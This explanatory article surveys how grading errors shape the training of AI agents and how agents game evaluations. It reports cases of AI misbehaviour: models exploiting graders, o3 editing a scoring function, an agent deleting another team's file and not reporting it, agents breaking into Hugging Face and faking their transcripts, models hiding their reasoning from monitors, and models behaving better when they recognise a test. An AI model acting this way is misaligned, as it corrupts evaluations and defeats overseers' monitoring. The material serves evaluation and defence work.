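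Some models still learn well when many of the rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment from the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. Another group limited the length of training and penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, and random errors then lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

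A rising test score also doesn't prove that the grades were good. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noisy grades may partly reflect that choice.

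### Errors that the model can cause

Grading errors stop cancelling out when they depend on what the agent does. In *Gaming the Judge*, invented progress raised the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o passed from about 29% to 56%. If that grader supplied the reward, an agent that failed 80% of the time could add about 0.22 to its average reward by inventing progress (0.8 × 0.27, assuming no effect on its successes). If the grader also passed 95% of real successes, the agent would have to raise its true success rate by about 33 percentage points to gain as much without inventing progress.

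Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors by adding them to a perfect grader. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals. Both models began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% when the grades were correct. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to use another format. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words, which the language detector failed to recognize as English.

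False passes had worse effects. Accuracy was 85.6% with correct grades, but it levelled off at 64.3% when the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python". The model trained with the "Certainly" grader usually still did the calculation after opening with that word, while the model trained with the "python" grader wrote some code, did not run it, and made up the output.

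Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantage that a perfect grader would give all the answers containing the trigger. If the trigger is common at first and this average is negative, training tends to collapse. If the average is positive, training tends to level off too early. A rare trigger with a negative average usually disappears before the model can exploit it.

The grader's error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict how well training turned out. One grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, whether too high or too low. When the researchers made it accept errors in only one direction, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the grader now rewarded consistent errors in that direction.

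They also tried a perfect grader on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the early levelling off, but it was needed on every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Models have found similar weaknesses without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model grader that tended to accept answers that began with a typical reasoning phrase. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted. By contrast, when researchers trained a model with weak unit tests for simple Python problems, false passes raised the reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The false passes did not become more common over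 800 steps, apparently because the model could not produce them at will.

This evidence comes mostly from mathematics and short programs. Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026 and found none that measured how grading errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. An agent has more ways to influence its grader than a model doing mathematics, so these results could understate the problem.

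### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can train models on work with no single right answer, such as medical advice, by using a rubric's weighted score as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study from the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded answers during training, but its grades did not affect the reward.

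With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. To see what the model was learning, the researchers looked at criteria the grader had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. At first, all three panel members rejected 39% of these criteria in medicine and 63% in science. By the end, those shares had risen to 65% and 75%. With the strong grader, the shares stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

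The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer implied or left out. In most of the rest, the answer covered the right topic but did not make the required claim.

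Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward alone did not reveal this decline, so someone watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

A better grader could not make up for gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

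About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other undesirable content. Listing the facts a good answer needs is easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims as training went on. The evidence is correlational, and each configuration was trained only once. The judges may also dislike long answers, although that would not explain the extra false claims.

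Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly a model learns to exploit a grader's bias. They added 0.5 to a rubric grader's score whenever the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They also recorded the original score, which let them see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

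In six of eight runs with Qwen3-4B, the model began exploiting the reward between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it never did. On instruction-following tasks, it exploited the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. At the start, the words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared less often in good answers, so ordinary learning may have helped the model find the first bonus and hindered it from finding the second. A short trial run could easily miss the self-praise problem.

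The exploitation also damaged the model's real performance. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised the score to 47.4 without the self-praise bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus.

Developers can look for such a gap by regrading answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps on unfamiliar questions, using both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. It also tracks the reward on the complete rubric, because a remedy that only slows learning can seem to prevent exploitation. Its own remedy leaves out random criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training.

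### ParaAgent's training judge

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, disclose much more about their grader than most. Their agent, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, searches for software tools and uses them to answer requests. It makes eight attempts at each task. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads the request, the tool results and the final answer, but not the agent's reasoning. It decides whether the answer is complete, whether it reports the tool results faithfully, and whether those results contain enough evidence. The paper prints the full grading prompt and explains how the three verdicts become a reward:

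| Verdicts | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|
| Complete, faithful and based on enough evidence | 1.5 |
| Faithful, but either incomplete or short of evidence | 0.5 |
| Enough evidence, but unfaithful claims | 0 |
| Too little evidence, and not both complete and faithful | −0.5 |

On 100 attempts that people had labelled, the judge agreed with the human verdict 89% of the time on completeness, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on evidence. Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge provides a reliable reward.

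The judge was probably reliable enough to help with training. On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate from 31.9% to 49.7%, as graded by a different model, GPT-4.1. On the smaller API-Bank benchmark, which is graded by code, the accuracy of the agent's tool calls rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. However, the reward also included credit for using the right tools, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the judge.

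The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The reward depends on three verdicts, and the judge may have got all three right on as few as 53% of attempts or as many as 81%. The judge's accuracy on evidence was measured at 81%, but with 100 labels the true figure could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. The paper also doesn't report false passes and false fails separately. It calls the labelled attempts "gold" trajectories, and if most of them were good, a judge that approved everything would also have scored well.

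Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training on grades from judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse, while training on grades from judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. The accuracy of ParaAgent's judge is mostly between those figures, but the judges in the study graded answers to questions with known solutions, so the thresholds may not apply to an agent that uses tools.

The reward table also gives the agent an incentive to invent an answer when the tools fail. If the agent honestly reports the failure, it gets −0.5. If it invents an answer, it also gets −0.5 if the judge detects this, but 0.5 if the judge rates the answer complete and faithful. The judge does re-evaluate answers it has rated complete and faithful but short of evidence, which should catch some of these cases.

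A judge with these accuracy figures is good enough to start training with, but the figures don't show that the trained agent earned its reward without exploiting the judge's mistakes. To check that, people would need to label failed attempts from the start and end of training and see whether the false-pass rate had risen. A hundred failures from each point would be enough to detect a large rise, but not a small one.

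### Rewarding the outcome or the steps

When training rewards only the outcome, it reinforces every action in a successful attempt equally. If a support agent forgets to verify the customer but still issues the right refund, training reinforces the omission along with the refund. Rewarding individual steps should give the model more precise feedback, and it can help on tasks where every attempt fails. But the model can then earn reward for steps that look right without helping to complete the task.

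ParaAgent's training combines both. The agent gets a small reward for following the required format at each step and a larger one for planning its tool calls in a workable order. It receives the planning reward only if the answer also earned a positive reward. Yue and colleagues removed these parts one at a time:

| Version | Success on ToolBench | Success on API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.7% | 24% |
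| No format reward | 44.2% | 14% |
| No planning reward | 44.6% | 18% |
| Planning reward even when the answer fails | 40.6% | 20% |

On ToolBench, rewarding plans regardless of the outcome was worse than not rewarding them. A plan can be consistent and still omit a tool that the task needs. API-Bank has only 50 tasks, so the differences there are two to five tasks.

How the rewards are combined also matters. ParaAgent compares each type of reward with the group separately, then adds up the advantages. Adding the rewards before the comparison produced an agent that found more of the right tools but completed fewer tasks. In both versions, the algorithm applies one combined advantage to the whole attempt, so the step rewards make the total score more informative without showing which step was wrong.

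Another approach is to train a model to score each step of the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 43% of the reward gained from such a grader disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, which means that much of the gain came from style. In another case, a small model trained on step scores fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics problems. Researchers avoided that failure by using step scores only when every attempt in a group had failed. It seems sensible to treat agents similarly by default, rewarding the outcome where a check can establish it and using step scores mainly where the outcome gives the model nothing to learn from.

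### A penalty on written reasoning

Grading the agent's written reasoning carries an extra risk, because developers also read that reasoning to check whether the agent is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's reasoning during training. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

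During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

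In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the difference, although two small runs are not enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

In 2025, OpenAI tested the effect of basing part of an agent's reward on its reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, a language model read the agent's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which caught more hacks than watching the agent's actions alone. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward helped at first, but with more training, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking. A developer who wants to use an agent's reasoning to detect cheating should therefore not base the reward on that reasoning, even if the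 monitor is accurate.

### When reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research showed this in 2025. They taught a model ways to hack rewards, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training. The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code.

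Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the hacking prevented the wider misbehavior. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable also worked surprisingly well, perhaps because the model then didn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. The researchers supplied the hacking methods and picked tasks where they would work, so the study shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehavior but not how often it does in normal training.

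Later work found a similar spread without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of hacking that did little harm. The rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would cause serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training on examples without any oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, which probably made it easier for the hacking to carry over between them.

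Models can also learn to hack from other models' transcripts. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained six models on another model's transcripts, only 1.2% of which contained hacks, and then used reinforcement learning. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Checking the grader used in reinforcement learning would not have removed the hacks from the transcripts. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* also identifies training on examples as an especially effective stage for improving Gemini's behaviour. When a model misbehaves, it therefore makes sense to check the examples it was trained on as well as the reward.

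### What laboratories say about checking graders

OpenAI gives the most specific public advice, in its guide for customers who train its models. The guide tells them to collect answers of known quality, confirm that the grader ranks those answers correctly, and add difficult cases as they find them. They should also run several attempts and reference answers through the grader to see whether its scores are stable. During training, they should compare the grader's scores with those of human experts. If the grader's scores are high and the experts' are low, the model has probably learned to exploit the grader.

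This is good advice, but the guide doesn't specify a minimum accuracy or how many expert labels customers need. OpenAI also planned to make exploitation easier to spot during training, but it is winding the service down.

Google's account of the reasoning penalty is useful because it reports a mistake in the company's own training and measures the result. In Barber and Denain's interviews, resistance to reward hacking came first. But neither source shows how often the graders used to train a released model passed failed work, which would be the best evidence of what the model learned.

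## Preventing and detecting agents that game the grader

Most of the faulty checks described so far went wrong by accident. An agent can also look for a fault or create one, and training on imperfect grades can teach it to do so. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, which makes it easier to apply, and the score is just as wrong without that intent.

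### How agents get undeserved passes

Some agents **find the answer** instead of working it out. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised the benchmark, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. Answers also leak into papers and blog posts, where an agent may come across them in an ordinary search.

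An agent can also **alter the check**. In one of METR's programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes the reasoning in which o3 openly described this plan.

An agent that **fits the visible tests** writes code that returns the expected values for the test inputs it can see without solving the general problem. The code passes those tests but fails on almost any other input.

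Finally, an agent can **meet a target as worded** while defeating its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from tests by the security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

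In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, in which agents turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks and submit a "flag", a string that serves as proof of success. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to have network access only to install software packages. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models combined vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research environment and at Hugging Face to obtain test solutions.

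METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many already had their flags by unauthorised means. These agents expected a check on how they had obtained the flags, although OpenAI's grader made none, so they looked for ways to fake or delete their own transcripts.

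### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they cheat at ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant of each scenario five times. Gray Swan counts an attempt as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. A model's score is the share of its attempts that involve cheating, averaged over the scenarios.

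GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, but the small ones may be. If each scenario had a single variant, a model would make 125 attempts, and 0.8% would be one attempt. Even with several times as many attempts, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) could easily be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot easily check which actions it counted.

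Cheating rates were higher in other tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 transcripts from 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 33.0% of attempts involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI caught every model trying to cheat some of the time and found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried. But NIST, the US standards agency, cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more. AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability, which could explain why the pattern differs from one set of models to another.

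### When the model knows it is in a test

A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more in ordinary use if it behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the blogger added one line at the start of the prompt, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

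Suppose a model recognises a share *s* of its test attempts as tests. If it cheats at rate *a* in those and at rate *b* in the rest, the measured rate is

*m* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

With *a* = 7% and *b* = 34%, the benchmark result would be 34% if the model never recognised the test, 20.5% if it did so half the time, and 7% if it always did. The same model could therefore get a rate nearly five times lower, and so look more honest, on a benchmark that was easier to recognise. Even the 34% may be too low, since the model may have recognised some of those attempts as tests without the extra line.

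This was a single task, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The drop may also have occurred because the added line hinted at how the agent should behave. In Kouremetis's study, explicit warnings against cheating produced a similar drop, from 33.0% to 8.5%, that didn't depend on changing whether the models thought they were being tested. A useful control would be a line that asks for honest work but doesn't mention a benchmark.

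Still, other evidence suggests that recent models respond to being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Running the same scenarios with and without cues that they are tests, as peralice did, would give at least a rough estimate.

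The choice of scenarios also affects how models compare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's tracker, but on a benchmark that peralice is helping to build, Fable cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus in about 30%. A developer choosing between the two would learn more from scenarios close to its own work than from either average.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Most tests of cheating examine one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study agents that could see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong value in its visible tests, so every correct solution failed those tests. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

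Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which the harness labelled as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the record shows agents both that a cheat is allowed and how to do it. The label would explain why accepted cheats spread most, and the working code would explain why agents also copy rejected ones.

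When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the shared record, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

About 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 attempts where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and none of the tasks could be passed honestly. The results show how easily cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often that happens in working teams of agents.

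Even so, they are a reason to give each attempt in a benchmark its own isolated environment. If attempts share files or messages, one agent's cheating can change how the others behave, so their results are no longer independent.

### Keeping answers and grading code out of reach

The most direct defence is to keep the answers and the grading code off any machine the agent can reach. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for workplace tasks, describes a harness that adds the grading files only after cutting off the agent's access. The developers also isolate each workspace, restrict the agent's tools and check whether the agent retrieved benchmark material from outside. In an audit of 4,352 attempts, they confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. The true number may be higher, because they confirmed a case only if they could link a specific action to manipulation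 of the grading.

Restricting internet access can change scores considerably. NIST reports that when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are hosted, models' performance fell by about 15%. But a test of web research such as BrowseComp has to leave the web open, and encrypting its answers did not stop Claude Opus 4.6 from getting them.

A restricted network also needs testing, because a capable agent may find a way out. During one AISI evaluation, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage, but believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

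Instructions not to cheat are useful alongside these barriers but are a poor substitute for them. Kouremetis's strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, but eight of the 22 models still passed some attempts by cheating. Cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more with a warning than without one, though each model made only 23 attempts per prompt, so some of those increases could be due to chance.

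No barrier can remove an answer that the model memorised in training. In *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, Endor Labs removed 63 solutions to coding tasks because the model had recalled the published fix. The main protection is to use new or private tasks.

### Grading in a fresh environment

If the grader runs on the machine where the agent worked, it may use files or software that the agent has changed. The harness can avoid this by copying only the requested output to a clean machine and running the original tests there. PaperBench similarly runs each agent's code on a fresh machine before a model grades it. Testing on a clean machine would have stopped the agent that could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by overwriting the tests, and probably o3's edit to the shared library.

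Submitted code has to run during grading, so it should run separately from the program that records the score. When a task's result is a change to the environment, such as a changed database or a reconfigured server, the harness can save a copy of the final state and inspect it from outside with trusted tools.

Grading on a clean machine does not help when the agent found the answer elsewhere. The flags that OpenAI's agents took were genuine, so they would have passed the check on any machine.

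### Holding back tests

Hidden tests protect against code written to fit the visible ones. The agent can use a few visible tests while it works, but its score depends on others it has never seen. The hidden tests should check the same stated requirements with different inputs.

Hidden tests are less useful for identifying which agents cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files on programming problems where cheating was easy, and used human review to verify all three. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. One reason is that honest but mistaken code can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Hidden tests can therefore prevent an undeserved pass, but they don't show whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

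Hidden tests also stop being hidden if an agent can submit repeatedly and see its score each time. A benchmark can limit the number of submissions or return the hidden score only at the end. Neither works in training, because the model has to receive a reward after every attempt, so developers need another set of tests that never affects the reward.

### Planting tasks that only a cheat can pass

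A developer can measure cheating by including tasks that can't be passed honestly, such as the problems Vaid used from the ImpossibleBench set. A pass then indicates cheating, so the developer doesn't need to interpret the agent's motives. It is best to mix these tasks with ordinary ones and to give the agent an honest alternative, such as reporting that the tests are faulty.

Even this signal needs checking, because Vaid's first automatic detector was right about only 78% of the submissions it flagged. A revised version was right at least 99% of the time. AI reviewers also read every flagged submission, and they treated it as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the wrong test value.

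An impossible task shows what an agent does when it cannot succeed honestly. Agents may cheat less when honest work can succeed, so the cheating rate on impossible tasks is a poor estimate of the share of ordinary passes that are undeserved. The machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) are closer to normal work because they can be done honestly, but each contains an optional shortcut that raises the visible score and fails on hidden data.

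The drawback is that somebody must decide whether the agent used the shortcut. Two AI judges, one built on Claude and one on GPT, agreed on about 94% of 1,258 attempts. Agreement ranged from 87% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview's attempts to 98% on GPT-5.4's. In one of the three tasks, all 41 cases that the judges agreed were reward hacking could be identified only from the whole attempt, because no single piece of code showed it.

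### Reviewing transcripts

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative to reading the transcript. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the attempt either. *why do models task game* gives a typical example of reasoning before a misleading report, "Let me summarize what I've done," which states no plan to deceive.

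Claims in the transcript can mislead even a reviewer who is looking for cheating. An automated grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, which the model had described as using different numbers from the ones in its code. The model's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first took the flags for false alarms.

AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both use a language model to search transcripts for cheating. CAISI has people confirm each case of successful cheating it reports. AISI tested its monitor on known examples to estimate how many cases it misses, and treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds.

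Hall and Thompson tested such AI auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. When the auditors raised false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models that had been instructed to do badly. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report that appears to cover the same study, gives a 98% detection rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

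Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Here it is

2,000 / (2,000 + 3,000) = 40%,

so a person checking the alarms would find that three in five were false. Precision depends heavily on how common cheating is. The table assumes that the auditor catches 98% of reward hacking and wrongly flags 5% of innocent transcripts. The first and last rows use Gray Swan's rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra.

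| Transcripts with reward hacking | Real catches per 10,000 transcripts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | 6,154 | 186 | 97% |
| 3.3% | 323 | 484 | 40% |
| 0.8% | 78 | 496 | 14% |

With these error rates, the reported 40% corresponds to cheating in about 3.3% of transcripts. The auditor is very useful for a model that cheats often, but most of its alarms are false when cheating is rare.

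Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are better suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is than to catching every case. The correction for a grader's errors described earlier makes such estimates possible, but when misbehaviour is rare, a small mistake about the auditor's false-alarm rate can change the estimate greatly. In the last row, the auditor flags 5.7% of transcripts. If the developer believed the auditor's false-alarm rate was 4% when it was actually 5%, the corrected estimate would be 1.9%, more than twice the true 0.8%.

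A second review of the flagged transcripts can remove many false alarms, and only the passing attempts need checking if the aim is to protect the score. The second reviewer has to tell cheating from honest failure, and weak models struggle to do this. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compared three models as monitors on one task and found that the most capable model was best at telling cheating from honest failure. When the models attempted the task themselves, that model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, while one of the others succeeded in two and the other in none.

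Developers can also test a detector by planting known cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes inserting the correct answer into transcripts that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 transcripts in which nothing the agent did could have produced the answer, and only 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had computed it.

All this assumes that the transcript is genuine. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found ways to make a record show commands they had not run. Gans and Holden's economic model suggests that stronger auditing makes the agents that still cheat hide it better. In the model, even rare audits can deter cheating if the evidence survives and agents cannot predict which attempts will be audited. The harness should therefore write its log somewhere the agent cannot reach, and wait until attempts finish before randomly choosing which to audit.

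### Scoring a detected cheat

Once a reviewer has confirmed a cheat, the developer can count the attempt as a failure or exclude it. The choice makes a large difference to the score. Kouremetis's published rates imply that 210 of the 506 attempts with the ordinary prompt passed, and that 78 of those passes involved cheating. Agents also cheated in 89 attempts that failed.

| Treatment | Calculation | Success rate |
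|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cheating | 210 / 506 | 41.5% |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 132 / 506 | 26.1% |
| Leave out cheated passes | 132 / 428 | 30.8% |
| Leave out every attempt with cheating | 132 / 339 | 38.9% |

Leaving out every attempt with cheating nearly restores the original score. Agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and leaving out those attempts would then make the test easier for the agents that cheat most. Counting a cheated pass as a failure is the better default, because the agent has not shown that it can do the task. The resulting score may be too low, since the agent might have succeeded honestly without the shortcut. Removing the shortcut and rerunning the task would show whether it can.

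Leaving an attempt out makes more sense when the task is flawed, for instance if its instructions contained the answer or no honest solution could pass. A memorised fix is a borderline case because the agent has broken no rule, but the pass is poor evidence that it could solve a new problem.

Evaluators should also report the amount of cheating separately, because a single success rate cannot distinguish an agent that cheats from one that fails, and that difference matters when deciding which agent to trust with unsupervised work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, a Claude Opus agent recorded 22 passes and a GPT-Sol agent recorded 21. One of the Opus passes and ten of the GPT-Sol passes were gamed, leaving 21 and 11 legitimate passes.

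Undecided cases need their own category, like a grader's "Unknown" answers. The same paper found gaming in 25.8% of a Gemini agent's attempts, but its detector reached no verdict on more than a quarter of all attempts. Leaving out the undecided attempts would raise the rate to 36.2%. The true rate could be anywhere from 25.8%, if none of the undecided attempts involved gaming, to 54.6%, if all of them did.

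## Disclosing enough for outsiders to check the grading

Suppose a developer reports that its agent completed 62% of a benchmark's tasks. Readers cannot work out the true success rate from that figure unless they also know the grader's error rates. If the grader passes 95% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones, the true rate is about 63%. If those figures are 80% and 20%, it is about 70%, and if they are 98% and 30%, it is about 47%.

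A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a grader's errors raise or lower an agent's score. Suppose a developer reports a 62% pass rate and adds that the grader agrees with experts on 90% of attempts. The other 10% of verdicts are wrong, so the true pass rate is 52% if all the errors are false passes and 72% if they are all false fails. Two equally good agents could therefore have scores 20 points apart, even if each was graded with 90% accuracy.

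The reader also needs to know how many attempts crashed and how they were counted. Suppose an agent made 1,000 attempts, 80 crashed, and 570 of the other 920 passed. The pass rate is 62% of graded attempts but 57% of all attempts, and it would have been 65% of all attempts if every crashed one had passed. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for testing and training models and found none that reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing how many, and some counted them in the score without saying so.

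### What to publish with each score

Each item in the table settles a different doubt about a published score.

| Item | The doubt it settles |
|---|---|
| Type and version of the grader | Whether two scores came from the same grader |
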